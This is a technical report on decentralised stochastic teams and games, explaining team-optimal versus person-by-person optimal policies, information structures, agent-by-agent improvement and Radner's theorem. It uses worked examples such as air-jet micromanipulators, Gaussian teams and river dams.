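# Decentralised stochastic teams and games: why the best joint policy is hard to find without shared information or coordination

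## Teams, games and who knows what

A stochastic team is a group of decision makers who share one objective and act on a system that changes partly at random, each using its own information. The generators of a power grid form such a team. The control centre at each generator reads local measurements, but its decisions affect variables across the whole grid. Unlike rivals, the members of a team have no reason to deceive or outdo one another. They can still settle on decision rules far worse than the best available ones, with no member able to improve matters alone, and even a designer who knows the whole system may be unable to compute the best rules. Economists, control theorists and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have all worked on these problems, and they call a decision maker an agent, a controller or a DM. This report usually uses "agent".

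### Air jets under one camera

In *Designing decentralized controllers for distributed-air-jet MEMS-based micromanipulators by reinforcement learning*, Matignon, Laurent and colleagues simulated a real device that levitates a small object above a flat surface and moves it with air jets from 96 tiny nozzles. Each nozzle can blow one way, blow the opposite way, or have its valve closed, which leaves a weak vertical stream that keeps the object afloat. An overhead camera gives the object's position every hundredth of a second.

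A single computer that read the camera and set all the valves would need a channel to every valve and would have to choose among 3⁹⁶ combinations of settings, about 6 × 10⁴⁵, a hundred times a second. Matignon and colleagues instead gave each jet its own controller, which learns which setting to use. They broadcast the object's position to all the controllers, but no controller is told what the others are doing.

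Decentralised control can need far less memory than central control, even on a small task. To hold a cylinder still along one axis, ten controllers each stored a table of about 5,000 numbers (41 × 41 × 3). A central controller would have needed about 99 million (41 × 41 × 3¹⁰). After 300 practice runs, the ten controllers brought the cylinder to its target in about 0.2 seconds and kept it there with an oscillation of 0.1 mm.

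Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2019), in *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games*, use the air jets to motivate the general question of what agents can achieve when they all see the state of the system but none sees the others' actions. The terms needed to answer it are easiest to introduce with a single controller.

### One controller

The *state* $x$ of a system is a summary of its past that suffices for predicting its future. For the air jets it consists of the object's current and previous positions, because a single position says nothing about speed. At each time step the controller chooses an *action* $u$, pays a cost $c(x,u)$, and the system moves to a new state $x'$ with probability $P(x' \mid x,u)$. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that turns the controller's information into an action. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) consists of the states, the actions,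 the costs, the transition probabilities and a discount factor $\beta$ between 0 and 1, which makes later costs count for less. The controller wants the policy with the lowest expected discounted cost from every starting state:

$$J_x(\pi) = E^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \beta^t c(x_t,u_t) \,\Big|\, x_0 = x\Big].$$

With $\beta = 0.9$, the value used in the air-jet experiments, a cost ten steps in the future counts for about 35% of the same cost now, and a cost of 1 at every step adds up to a discounted total of 10. Lower cost is better throughout, but some sources, including Matignon and colleagues, maximise rewards instead. Their results appear here as rewards and are labelled that way.

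An MDP with finitely many states and actions always has an optimal policy of a very simple form, a fixed table that assigns one action to each state. Remembering the past or tossing coins gains nothing. The *Q-function* is a way to find that table. Its value $Q^*(x,u)$ is the expected long-run cost of taking action $u$ in state $x$ now and acting optimally ever after, so it satisfies

$$Q^*(x,u) = c(x,u) + \beta \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x,u)\, \min_{v} Q^*(x',v).$$

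A controller that has these numbers need plan no further: in each state, the action with the smallest value is optimal.

*Q-learning* estimates the same numbers from experience, without knowledge of $c$ or $P$. Each time the controller takes $u$ in $x$, incurs a cost $c$ and lands in $x'$, it moves its estimate for $(x,u)$ part of the way towards $c + \beta \min_v Q(x',v)$. The estimates converge to $Q^*$ if the controller keeps trying every action in every state and shrinks its steps at a suitable rate, and if the system's costs and probabilities stay the same. The last condition fails once other learners join in.

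### Several agents

In a *stochastic game*, $N$ agents act on one state at the same time. Agent $i$ picks an action $u^i$ from its own set. The joint action $\mathbf{u} = (u^1,\dots,u^N)$ determines the probabilities of the next state, $P(x' \mid x,\mathbf{u})$, and the cost to each agent, $c^i(x,\mathbf{u})$, which agent $i$ discounts by its own factor $\beta^i$. A *joint policy* $\pi = (\pi^1,\dots,\pi^N)$ contains one policy per agent, and $J^i_x(\pi)$ is agent $i$'s expected discounted cost from state $x$ when everyone follows it. A game with only one state is a repeated game, in which the agents face the same one-step problem repeatedly.

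If all agents but one keep their policies fixed, the remaining agent faces an ordinary MDP whose costs and transition probabilities depend on the others' policies. It can then use Q-learning with its usual convergence guarantee. If the others are also learning, their policies change, so the costs and transition probabilities for a given state and action change over time.

A *team* is a stochastic game in which all agents have the same cost function and discount factor. In a *common interest game*, which is slightly more general, some joint policies are best for every agent from every starting state, and any other joint policy is strictly worse for every agent when costs are summed over starting states. Suppose two firms each own half of the air jets, and one loses twice as much money as the other for each second of delay. Their costs differ, so they are not a team, but if they discount equally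 they rank all joint policies alike, and the game therefore has common interest. A general stochastic game may have no joint policy that is best for everyone.

### Best as a team, or best one agent at a time

Write $J(\pi)$ for a team's expected cost and $\pi^{-i}$ for the policies of all agents except $i$. Yüksel and Saldi (2017), in *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures, and Optimal Solutions*, state the two standards against which theorists measure a joint policy $\pi^*$. It is *team-optimal* if

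$$J(\pi^*) \le J(\pi) \quad \text{for every admissible joint policy } \pi,$$

and *person-by-person optimal* if

$$J(\pi^*) \le J(\pi^i, \pi^{*-i}) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every admissible } \pi^i.$$

"Admissible" means that each agent's rule uses only the information that agent has. A policy $\pi^*$ is team-optimal if it is at least as good as every admissible alternative, including those in which all agents change their rules at once. It is person-by-person optimal if no agent can improve the team's result by changing only its own rule. In a team, this is the same as a Nash equilibrium. Every team-optimal policy is person-by-person optimal, but a person-by-person optimal policy may not be team-optimal.

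This example, adapted from Mahajan and Yüksel in *Team Decision Theory*, is small enough to check by hand. The world is in condition A, B or C. Agent 1 can tell only whether the condition is A, and agent 2 can tell only whether it is C. Each acts once without seeing the other's choice. Agent 1 plays Up or Down, and agent 2 plays Left or Right. The team's costs are as follows.

| Condition (probability) | Up, Left | Up, Right | Down, Left | Down, Right |
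|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.3) | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| B (0.3) | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| C (0.4) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Somebody who saw the condition and chose both actions would play (Up, Right) in A, (Down, Right) in B and (Up, Left) in C, at an expected cost of 0.3. The two agents cannot do the same, because agent 1 would have to play Down in B and Up in C, and it cannot tell B from C. Each agent has four policies, so there are sixteen joint policies. In the best one, agent 1 plays Up in A and Down otherwise, while agent 2 plays Left in C and Right otherwise. Its expected cost is 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7.

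If agent 1 always plays Up and agent 2 always plays Left, the cost is 0.9. Any change by agent 1 alone raises the cost. Agent 2 can switch to Right whenever the condition is not C without changing the cost, but any other change it makes alone raises it. This joint policy is therefore person-by-person optimal, but it is not team-optimal.

The two gaps in this example show the two difficulties of the subject. The gap between 0.3 and 0.7 arises because information is spread among the agents, and they can't close it by agreeing on a plan beforehand if what each agent sees stays the same. This gap can be zero, as in the original version by Mahajan and Yüksel, which swaps Up and Down in condition C and lets the two agents reach 0.3 as well. The gap between 0.7 and 0.9 arises when the agents settle on the wrong joint policy. Both would prefer the better one, but they have to switch to it together.

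Agents can fail to coordinate because several joint policies are optimal. Matignon and colleagues point out that this can happen on the air-jet surface, where many paths carry an object across to its target. If half of the jets push along one path and half along another, the object may follow neither. The jets have to follow the same optimal policy without any communication.

### Why one controller with all the information has neither problem

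A central controller that holds everyone's information chooses the whole joint action. If two joint actions are equally good, it can pick either one, and the individual actions will still match. It also doesn't have to guess what anyone else knows.

A single controller's problem breaks into small pieces, as *The common-information approach to multi-agent teams* (Mahajan, 2024) shows for a one-step problem with $m$ possible observations and $k$ actions. There are $k^m$ policies, but the controller can choose the best action for each observation separately, which takes only $k \times m$ evaluations. Dynamic programming similarly splits up problems that run over time by working backwards from later decisions to earlier ones.

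The decomposition fails for a team. Agent 1's best action after a given observation depends on what agent 2 would do after each of its possible observations, and vice versa. Fixing one agent's rule and optimising the other's one observation at a time guarantees only a person-by-person optimum. When decisions extend over time, agent 1 also needs beliefs about agent 2's information, agent 2 needs beliefs about agent 1's beliefs, and so on indefinitely. The central controller avoids these problems, but it may still have a very large number of options to consider, such as the 3⁹⁶ valve settings.

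### Three levels of shared knowledge

How far a team falls short of a central controller depends on its *information structure*, which *Decentralized stochastic control* (Mahajan and Mannan, 2013) describes as "who knows what about the system and when". Here, an agent "knows" something only in the sense that it has received the data. Most results on teams fall under three information structures.

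| Level | What agent $i$ knows at time $t$ | Air-jet version |
|---|---|---|
| Shared state and actions | all states up to $t$ and everyone's past actions | camera, plus a broadcast of every valve's setting |
| Shared state, own actions | all states up to $t$, its own past actions and costs | camera only |
| Own observations | its own past and present observations and its own past actions | a few sensors near each jet |

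Agents who share the state and all actions, and who know the costs and probabilities, can each do the same computation as a central controller. Mahajan and Yüksel treat such complete sharing as equivalent to a centralised system. The agents must still choose the same joint policy when several are equally good, which a common tie-breaking rule ensures. An agent that has to learn, and uses everyone's actions to do so, is called a *joint-action learner*. Its task gets harder as agents are added because the number of joint actions grows exponentially.

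Hiding the other agents' actions does no harm at the planning stage, provided that everyone still sees the state. The optimal centralised policy is a table from states to joint actions, and agent $i$ needs only its own column. Hidden actions become a problem when the agents must learn the table. An *independent learner*, which sees only the state and its own actions and costs, cannot tell whether a bad result came from its own action, from chance, or from a teammate's experiment. Yongacoglu and colleagues give other settings that fit this pattern: markets in which everyone observes the price, road networks in which an app broadcasts the delays, and robots with several motors whose combined actions are too numerous for one learner.

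An agent that has only its own observations may be unable to carry out its part of the central optimum, so planning itself becomes harder. Matignon and colleagues tried this version too. They removed the camera, put sensors between the nozzles, and gave each controller five yes-or-no readings of whether the object lay above a nearby sensor. Over 400 learning episodes, ordinary Q-learning delivered the object to its target in 63% of cases on average, while SOaN, an algorithm the same group designed for independent learners, managed 81%. The object's paths were less precise than with the camera, but the comparison does not isolate the camera's effect, because the camera-guided controllers started from a hand-designed pattern of pushes and the sensor-guided ones started from nothing. The general model for this level is the *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP.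 Solving one exactly takes an enormous amount of computation in the worst case, even when everything in the model is finite.

Many real systems lie between full information sharing and none. Under *delayed sharing*, each agent learns the others' observations and actions $k$ steps late. With $k = 0$ the team is effectively centralised, and as $k$ grows without limit the team approaches one whose members have only their own observations.

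### Where the theory came from

Team theory began with the study of organisations. Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, introduced the team as a particularly simple form of organisation, to be analysed before more complicated ones. Radner and Marschak's *Team Decision Problems* (1955) developed into Radner's 1962 article of the same title, which gave a theorem on when person-by-person optimality is enough for a jointly optimal policy. McGuire (1961), in *Some Team Models of a Sales Organization*, applied the theory to the sales force of a wholesale bakery. In control theory, Hans Witsenhausen studied teams whose members act in sequence, so that one agent's action can change what another observes. His two-step problem of 1968 showed that the standard linear methods can fail in such teams. AI researchers came to the subject through learning. Ming Tan tested Q-learners that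 hunted together in a simulated predator-prey world in 1993, Michael Littman proposed stochastic games as a framework for studying such learners, and Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier popularised the distinction between independent and joint-action learners in 1998. In 2002, Daniel Bernstein and colleagues established how hard it is to plan for a team whose members see only their own observations.

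## Agent-by-agent improvement and where it gets stuck

A team with too many joint policies to compare can still improve one agent at a time. The procedure starts from any joint policy. It holds every rule fixed except agent 1's, and replaces that one with a *best reply*, a rule with the lowest team cost against the others' current rules. It then does the same for agent 2, with agent 1's new rule in place, and keeps going round the team until nobody's rule changes. Each step is a single-agent problem. Coordinate descent uses the same idea to minimise a function of many variables by adjusting one variable at a time.

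### Why the procedure stops

Suppose first that each agent acts once and has finitely many possible rules, as in the example with conditions A, B and C. Agents change their rules one at a time, and only when the change strictly lowers the team's cost $J$. Since the cost falls with every change, no joint policy can occur twice. There are only finitely many joint policies, so the changes must eventually stop. The final joint policy is person-by-person optimal, because otherwise some agent could still lower the cost by changing its rule.

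The argument also works for a team that acts repeatedly and shares the state, although the cost now has a separate value $J_x$ for each starting state $x$. When the others' rules are fixed, the remaining agent faces an MDP, so a single table from states to actions is best for it from every starting state. Switching to that table lowers the cost from at least one starting state and raises it from none. The sum of $J_x$ over all states therefore falls with every change, so the process must again stop after finitely many changes.

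In *Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning*, Bertsekas (2019) proved the same result for a procedure that takes less computation, in which no agent solves a whole MDP. In each state, agent 1 picks the best action for the current step, assuming that its teammates act as before and that everyone follows the old joint policy afterwards. Agent 2 then does the same, given agent 1's new action, and so on. With $m$ agents and $s$ actions each, this takes at most $s \times m$ evaluations per state, compared with $s^m$ for a joint choice. For the 96 air jets, that is 288 instead of $3^{96}$. The proof requires each agent to keep its current action if that action is tied for best. Without this rule, the team may keep switching among equally good policies, though its cost still converges to that of a person-by-person optimal policy.

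The procedure can also be slow. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025) constructs one-state teams in which best replies from some starting points can take exponentially many steps in the size of the game.

### A game with two stopping points

Yongacoglu and colleagues use a two-agent team to show how bad a stopping point can be. At every time step, each agent picks action 1 or 2, and both incur the cost in the table below, where $a$ is any positive number.

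| | Agent 2 plays 1 | Agent 2 plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays 1 | $a$ | $a+1$ |
| Agent 1 plays 2 | $a+1$ | $-a$ |

Take $a = 5$ and $\beta = 0.9$. If both agents always play 1, the team pays 5 per step, a discounted total of 50. An agent that switched to 2 alone would raise the cost to 6 per step, so (1,1) is person-by-person optimal. If both always play 2, the cost is −5 per step, which is a gain, and the total is −50. No agent wants to leave (2,2) either, and it is the team optimum. The two equilibria differ by

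$$\frac{a}{1-\beta} - \frac{-a}{1-\beta} = \frac{2a}{1-\beta} = 100.$$

Yongacoglu and colleagues point out that this gap can be arbitrarily large. Raising $a$ widens it but doesn't help a team leave (1,1), because one agent switching alone still makes the team worse off by 1 per step, and the procedure never considers a joint switch.

The procedure's end point depends on where it starts and which agent moves first. From (2,1), agent 1's best reply is 1, which takes the team to the bad equilibrium, while agent 2's best reply is 2, which takes it to the good one. Bertsekas uses a nearly identical game to show that the order of moves also matters for his procedure, which needs less computation. If the starting point and the order are random, the team has an even chance of reaching the optimum. A designer who knows the costs can therefore run the procedure a few times and keep the best result.

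Restarting works much less well in larger teams. Suppose a team of $N$ agents has a cost of 5 plus 1 for each agent that plays 2, except that the cost is −5 if everyone plays 2. With two agents, this is the same game as before. An agent prefers 2 only if all its teammates already play 2. The procedure therefore finds the optimum from a random start only if everyone begins on 2, or exactly one agent begins on 1 and moves first. The probability of this is $1/2^{N-1}$, or 1 in 512 for ten agents.

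Optimising several agents' rules together can help, but Bertsekas warns that methods for choosing which agents to group are likely to depend on the problem and may offer no meaningful guarantee. Constraints that tie the agents' actions together can also block agent-by-agent improvement. If two generators must jointly produce exactly 100 megawatts, neither can change its output alone, so every feasible split is agent-by-agent optimal, however wasteful it is. Bertsekas (2020) describes a case of this kind in *Multiagent Value Iteration Algorithms in Dynamic Programming and Reinforcement Learning*.

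Learning researchers still use the method and accept its limits. *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Mean-Field Subsampling* (2026) alternates best replies between a global agent and a group of local agents, and guarantees an equilibrium that is a local maximum of the team's reward.

### What best replies can settle for the whole team

Best replies can also shorten the search for the true optimum. Mahajan and Mannan explain the method using an example in which two devices share a radio channel. Each device can store one packet, and a transmission succeeds only if the channel is idle and the other device does not transmit. Each device observes its own buffer and, one step late, whether the other transmitted. If either transmits, both also observe whether the channel was busy.

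If packets arrive at the two devices independently, then whatever rule device 2 follows, device 1 has a best reply that uses only its current buffer and the history both devices share. This holds when device 2 follows an optimal rule, and the same argument applies with the devices reversed. Some team-optimal policy therefore has both devices ignore their past buffer contents, so the designer can search only policies of this kind.

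The argument shows what an optimal rule may look like but does not identify it. If the agents search for it by taking turns choosing best replies, they may again get stuck in a bad equilibrium. Mahajan and Mannan add that agents who consider only rules that stay fixed over time may miss better rules that change.

### Everyone switching at once

Agents without a schedule may all revise their rules at once. The proof above then fails because each agent computes its best reply to rules that its teammates are about to change. Bertsekas gives an example with two agents in which the cost is 1 if both play 0, 2 if both play 1, and 0 if they differ. Starting from (0,0), each agent could reduce the cost to 0 by switching alone, but both switch and the cost rises to 2.

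In the two-action game, simultaneous best replies can cycle forever. At (1,2), agent 1's best reply to 2 is 2, and agent 2's best reply to 1 is 1. Both switch, which takes them to (2,1), and there they both switch again for the same reason, returning to (1,2). With $a=5$, the cost is 6 at every step, the highest in the table.

An explicit timetable of turns would prevent this, but a decentralised team may have no way to agree on one. A simpler cure is *inertia*. An agent whose rule is already a best reply keeps it. Any other agent switches to a best reply with probability $1-\lambda$ and stays put with probability $\lambda$. If $\lambda = 1/2$ for both agents at (1,2), four outcomes are equally likely:

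- both switch, and the team moves to (2,1);
- neither switches, and the team stays at (1,2);
- only agent 1 switches, and the team settles at (2,2);
- only agent 2 switches, and the team settles at (1,1).

The team thus has an even chance of leaving the cycle in each round. After ten rounds, the chance that it is still cycling is 1 in 1,024.

The same reasoning covers every finite team in which the agents share the state. As the proof for taking turns showed, some sequence of single switches leads from any joint policy to an equilibrium. Under inertia, each switch in that sequence has a positive probability of happening while the other agents keep their policies. So there is a number of rounds $L$ and a probability $p > 0$ such that, from any joint policy, the team reaches an equilibrium within $L$ rounds with probability at least $p$. The probability that it has not reached one after $kL$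 rounds is at most $(1-p)^k$, which goes to zero as $k$ grows.

Inertia does not make the good equilibrium more likely than the bad one. In the two-action game with equal $\lambda$, the team ends at the bad equilibrium, (1,1), half the time. Unequal $\lambda$ values don't help in general. If agent 1 switches readily and agent 2 rarely, the team usually goes from (1,2) to the optimum but from (2,1) to (1,1).

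### Radner's theorem

For some teams a person-by-person optimal policy is always team-optimal. The main result of this kind comes from Radner's 1962 article, and it concerns *static* teams, in which no agent's action affects what any agent observes. Let agent $i$ observe $y^i$ and choose a real number $u^i$, and let the cost $c(\omega, \mathbf{u})$ depend on the random condition of the world $\omega$ and on the joint action. A joint policy $\pi^*$ is *stationary* if its expected cost is finite and, for every agent and almost every observation,

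$$E\left[\frac{\partial c}{\partial u^i}(\omega, \pi^*(y)) \,\Big|\, y^i\right] = 0.$$

In words, given what agent $i$ has seen, a very small change in its action does not alter the expected cost. When the derivatives exist and the actions are unrestricted, every person-by-person optimal policy with finite cost has this property.

*Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (Sanjari and Yüksel, 2018) states the theorem that a stationary $\pi^*$ is team-optimal under three conditions. First, for almost every $\omega$, the cost must be convex and differentiable in the joint action. *Convex* means that the cost of a blend of two joint actions never exceeds the same blend of their costs. Second, the expected cost must be bounded below. Third, the expected cost must be *locally finite* at $\pi^*$, which roughly means that it stays finite when the agents change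 their rules by small enough amounts.

The proof compares $\pi^*$ with an arbitrary rival $\pi$ by moving along the straight line between them. Let $F(\alpha)$ be the expected cost when each agent $i$ uses the blended rule $\pi^{*i} + \alpha(\pi^i - \pi^{*i})$. Because the team is static, changing $\alpha$ changes the actions but not the observations. For each outcome of chance, the joint action moves along a straight line, so the cost is convex in $\alpha$, and so is its average $F$. The slope of $F$ at the start is

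$$F'(0) = \sum_i E\left[\,E\left[\frac{\partial c}{\partial u^i}(\omega,\pi^*(y)) \,\Big|\, y^i\right]\big(\pi^i(y^i) - \pi^{*i}(y^i)\big)\right].$$

The conditional expectation can go inside because agent $i$'s change of action depends only on $y^i$. Stationarity makes every term zero. A convex function with zero slope at $\alpha=0$ cannot be lower at $\alpha=1$, so $\pi$ is no better than $\pi^*$. Even if $\pi$ changes all the agents' rules at once, the first-order effect is still the sum of the effects of changing each rule separately.

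Local finiteness justifies taking the derivative inside the expectation. Sanjari and Yüksel call the condition restrictive and describe how Krainak, Speyer and Marcus relaxed it. One relaxed version requires only that each term in the sum have a finite expectation for every rival policy with finite cost.

The theorem implies that the best joint policy is linear when the cost is a strictly convex quadratic and all the random variables are jointly Gaussian. Setting each derivative to zero gives a linear equation that relates agent $i$'s action to its estimates of the unknowns and of its teammates' actions. Because the variables are jointly Gaussian, the best estimate of one from another is linear, so if the teammates use linear rules, agent $i$'s best reply is linear too. Solving for the coefficients gives a stationary joint policy, which by the theorem is the best of all policies, including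 nonlinear ones.

### A Gaussian team worked through

Two agents try to match an unknown number $x$ with the sum of their actions, and large actions are expensive. The number is standard normal, with mean 0 and variance 1. Agent $i$ sees $y_i = x + v_i$, where the errors $v_1$ and $v_2$ are independent of $x$ and of each other and are also standard normal. The cost is

$$E\big[(x - u_1 - u_2)^2 + u_1^2 + u_2^2\big].$$

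Agent numbers are subscripts here to keep them apart from the squares. Setting the derivative with respect to $u_1$ to zero gives

$$u_1 = \tfrac12\big(E[x \mid y_1] - E[u_2 \mid y_1]\big).$$

Half of the variance of $y_1$ comes from $x$ and half from the error, so $E[x \mid y_1] = y_1/2$. Agent 2's error is independent of everything agent 1 sees, so $E[y_2 \mid y_1] = y_1/2$ as well. If agent 2 uses the rule $u_2 = k y_2$, agent 1's best reply is

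$$u_1 = \frac{1-k}{4}\, y_1.$$

At the solution both agents multiply their readings by the same coefficient $k$, so $k = (1-k)/4$, which gives $k = 0.2$. The expected cost for any common coefficient $k$ is $1 - 4k + 10k^2$, which is 0.60 at $k = 0.2$.

If the agents pooled their readings, their best estimate of $x$ would be $(y_1+y_2)/3$, and each would act on a third of it. The cost would be $5/9$, or about 0.556, which is about 0.044 lower than when they keep their readings separate.

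Agent-by-agent improvement finds the optimum quickly. Start with both agents doing nothing, at a cost of 1, and let them take turns:

| Step | Agent that moves | New coefficient | Team cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | agent 1 | 0.25 | 0.750 |
| 2 | agent 2 | 0.1875 | 0.609 |
| 3 | agent 1 | 0.203 | 0.601 |

The next coefficient is 0.199. Each new coefficient is on the opposite side of 0.2 from the last and a quarter as far away, so the sequence never reaches 0.2 but converges to it from any starting point.

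Başar (1975), in *Equilibrium Solutions in Two-Person Quadratic Decision Problems with Static Information Structures*, gave a general condition for this kind of convergence. The condition depends on the coefficients of the cost function and not on the probability distributions, as long as these have finite variances. The example meets it because a change in one agent's rule changes the other's best reply by at most half as much. With other such distributions, best replies would still converge to a unique solution, but that solution might not be linear.

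In a larger team, agents who all revise at once may never reach the optimum, even when the problem is convex. Suppose the same problem has five agents, each with its own reading. If all of them use the coefficient $k$, each agent's best reply has the coefficient $(1-4k)/4$. When all five start at 0 and revise together, they alternate between 0.25 and 0 forever. Both of these joint policies have a cost of 1, while the optimum, at 0.125, has a cost of 0.375. If the agents took turns, they would converge to the optimum, because taking turns is coordinate descent, which always converges on a strictly convex quadratic.

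### What fails without each condition

The two-action game lacks convexity. Its actions are separate points with nothing between them, but allowing agents to randomise does not cure the problem. If agent 1 plays 2 with probability $p$ and agent 2 does so with probability $q$, independently, the expected cost per step for $a=5$ is

$$5 + p + q - 12pq.$$

This cost is linear in $p$ for fixed $q$, and in $q$ for fixed $p$, so each agent's own problem is convex, but the joint problem is not. If both probabilities rise together from 0, the cost rises until they reach 1/12, then falls. An agent that expects its teammate to play 2 with probability below 1/12 does better to stay with 1. Without convexity, even static teams are hard to solve in general. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* cites a proof by Tsitsiklis and Athans that the general static problem is NP-hard, so no known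 method solves every large case in reasonable time.

Smoothness matters too. Consider the cost

$$10\,|u_1 + u_2| + u_1^2 + u_2^2,$$

which is strictly convex and has its minimum, zero, when both actions are 0. If agent 1 starts at 4, agent 2's best reply is −4. From (4,−4), either agent that moves alone towards 0 saves about 8 per unit on its square and pays 10 per unit for breaking the balance. Neither moves, and the team stays at a cost of 32. If both moved towards 0 at the same rate, the sum would stay at zero and the cost would fall all the way. The proof of Radner's theorem breaks down here because, at a sharp corner, the effect of a joint change is not the sum of the effects of single changes. *Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization* (2026) describes a game with the same stopping point, and shows that best replies reach the best equilibrium if the term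 the agents have in common is differentiable.

Agent-by-agent improvement can get stuck in a team with infinitely many agents, even when the team is static and its cost is convex and smooth. If the team minimises the average cost per agent, a change of rule by any finite number of agents has no effect on the average, so almost any joint policy is person-by-person optimal. Sanjari and Yüksel instead solve the problem for $N$ agents, let $N$ grow, and give conditions under which the limit of the optimal policies is optimal for the infinite team. These conditions are easier to meet if the agents are interchangeable.

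The convexity condition is stronger than necessary. Yüksel and Saldi show that the cost need not be convex in every state of the world, as long as it is convex when averaged over what remains unknown given all the agents' observations combined. In their example, $\omega$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and two agents choose numbers $u_1$ and $u_2$ from 1 to 2. The cost is $(u_1-2)^2 + (u_2-2)^2$ for $\omega$ up to 0.9 and $\sqrt{1+u_1} + \sqrt{1+u_2}$, which is not convex, above 0.9. The agents learn only whether $\omega$ is below 0.1. When it is not, they face a mixture of eight parts quadratic to one part square root, and the quadratic part easily outweighs the other, so the average cost is convex. The problem would stop being convex if both agents also learned whenever $\omega$ exceeded 0.9, so convexity depends on the information structure as well as the cost.

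The remaining condition is that actions do not affect observations. Suppose agent 1 sees a standard normal $x$ and chooses $u_1$, agent 2 sees only $u_1$ and chooses $u_2$, and the team's cost is $(x-u_2)^2$. This cost is convex, smooth and quadratic, and $x$ is Gaussian. The cost is zero if agent 1 plays $x$ and agent 2 copies it, or if agent 1 plays $-x$ and agent 2 reverses the sign. Under the policy halfway between these two, both agents always play 0 and the expected cost is 1. If the problem were convex in the policies, this midpoint would also have zero cost.

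The policy of always playing 0 is also person-by-person optimal. Agent 1 gains nothing by revealing $x$ to a teammate who ignores the message, and agent 2 gains nothing by using a message that is always 0. Witsenhausen's 1968 problem also has a quadratic cost and Gaussian variables, and Başar cites it as the reason Radner's theorem does not extend in general to teams in which actions affect observations. Ho and Chu (1972) showed in *Team Decision Theory and Information Structures in Optimal Control Problems* that some of these teams reduce to static ones, if every agent whose observations depend on a teammate's action also knows everything that the teammate knew.

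## When later agents know what earlier agents knew

A team is *dynamic* if at least one agent's action affects what another agent observes. Radner's theorem does not apply directly to dynamic teams, but some of them are equivalent to static teams. Whether a dynamic team has a static equivalent depends largely on what each agent knows when it acts.

### Three kinds of information structure

Control theorists usually classify information structures using a convention from Witsenhausen, in which each agent acts once, in an order fixed in advance. A controller that acts at ten time steps counts as ten agents. Let $I_i$ stand for everything agent $i$ knows when it acts, and let $I_k \subseteq I_i$ mean that agent $i$ knows everything agent $k$ knew. Yüksel and Saldi give the definitions as follows.

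- An information structure is *classical* if every agent knows everything that all earlier agents knew: $I_1 \subseteq I_2 \subseteq \dots \subseteq I_N$.
- It is *partially nested*, or quasi-classical, if $I_k \subseteq I_i$ whenever agent $k$'s action affects $I_i$.
- It is *nonclassical* if it is not partially nested. Some agent's information then depends on the action of a teammate who knew something that this agent does not.

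Three dams show the difference. Dam 1 stands on the north branch of a river, dam 2 on the south branch, and dam 3 below where the branches meet. The keepers act in that order. Each measures the water in their own reservoir and then decides how much to release. Water from dams 1 and 2 flows into reservoir 3, but neither upper dam affects the other.

| Information structure | Keeper 1 knows | Keeper 2 knows | Keeper 3 knows |
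|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | reading 1 | readings 1 and 2 | readings 1, 2 and 3 |
| Partially nested | reading 1 | reading 2 | readings 1, 2 and 3 |
| Nonclassical | reading 1 | reading 2 | readings 2 and 3 |

The three rows describe the same river and differ only in the phone calls between the keepers. In the middle row, keeper 2 does not know reading 1, so the structure is not classical. It is still partially nested, because water from dam 1 never reaches reservoir 2. In the last row, the level of reservoir 3 depends on how much keeper 1 released, and keeper 3 does not know the reading keeper 1 based that decision on.

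Every classical structure is partially nested. So is every static team, because no member's action affects anyone's information. A single controller that remembers everything has a classical structure, but if it forgets an observation that guided an earlier action, the structure can become nonclassical. If teammates share all their observations one step late, and actions also take one step to affect what teammates see, the structure is partially nested.

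### Subtracting a known action

Ho and Chu's 1972 result covers partially nested teams with linear dynamics. Suppose that reading 3 is

$$y_3 = r_3 + u_1 + u_2,$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the upper releases and $r_3$ is what the reading would have been without them. Rain and measurement error determine $r_3$, and no keeper can influence it.

The keepers agree on their rules in advance, so keeper 3 knows the others' rules. In the partially nested case, it also knows readings 1 and 2. It can therefore compute $u_1$ and $u_2$, even if nobody reports them, and subtract them from $y_3$ to get $r_3$. It could also reconstruct $y_3$ from $r_3$ and the first two readings, so knowing $(y_1, y_2, y_3)$ is equivalent to knowing $(y_1, y_2, r_3)$. Chance alone determines the second set.

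Each joint policy for the original team thus has a counterpart policy in a static team that produces the same actions, and so the same cost, for every outcome of chance. *Finite Model Approximations and Asymptotic Optimality of Quantized Policies* (2015) points out that the cost function is also unchanged. If the dynamics are linear, every later state is a linear function of the actions and the random variables, so a quadratic cost is convex in the actions. If the noise is also Gaussian, a linear joint policy is optimal for the static team by Radner's theorem. This policy is also linear in the original readings, because the actions that keeper 3 subtracts are linear in readings 1 and 2.

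The subtraction works only if the rules are deterministic, because keeper 3 cannot compute the result of a coin that keeper 1 tossed in private. Mahajan and Yüksel note that requiring deterministic rules does no harm, because no agent gains by randomising when the other rules are fixed.

Here is a two-agent case with numbers. An unwanted quantity $x$ is standard normal. Agent 1 sees $y_1 = x + v_1$ and adds $u_1$ to $x$. Agent 2 then sees $y_2 = x + u_1 + v_2$, remembers $y_1$, and adds $u_2$. The errors are independent and standard normal, and the cost is

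$$E\big[(x+u_1+u_2)^2 + u_1^2 + u_2^2\big].$$

Agent 2 first recovers $r = y_2 - u_1 = x + v_2$. Its best estimate of $x$ is $(y_1 + r)/3$, so it expects $m = (y_1+r)/3 + u_1$ to remain, and it does best to remove half of that. This leaves a cost of $m^2/2$, plus a constant for the error in its estimate. Agent 1 expects $m$ to be $y_1/2 + u_1$, so it minimises $\tfrac12(y_1/2+u_1)^2 + u_1^2$. The solution is

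$$u_1 = -\frac{y_1}{6}, \qquad u_2 = -\frac{y_1}{9} - \frac{y_2}{6},$$

with a cost of 7/12, or about 0.58, compared with 1 if neither agent acts. Agent 2 uses $y_1$ both as evidence about $x$ and to work out what agent 1 did.

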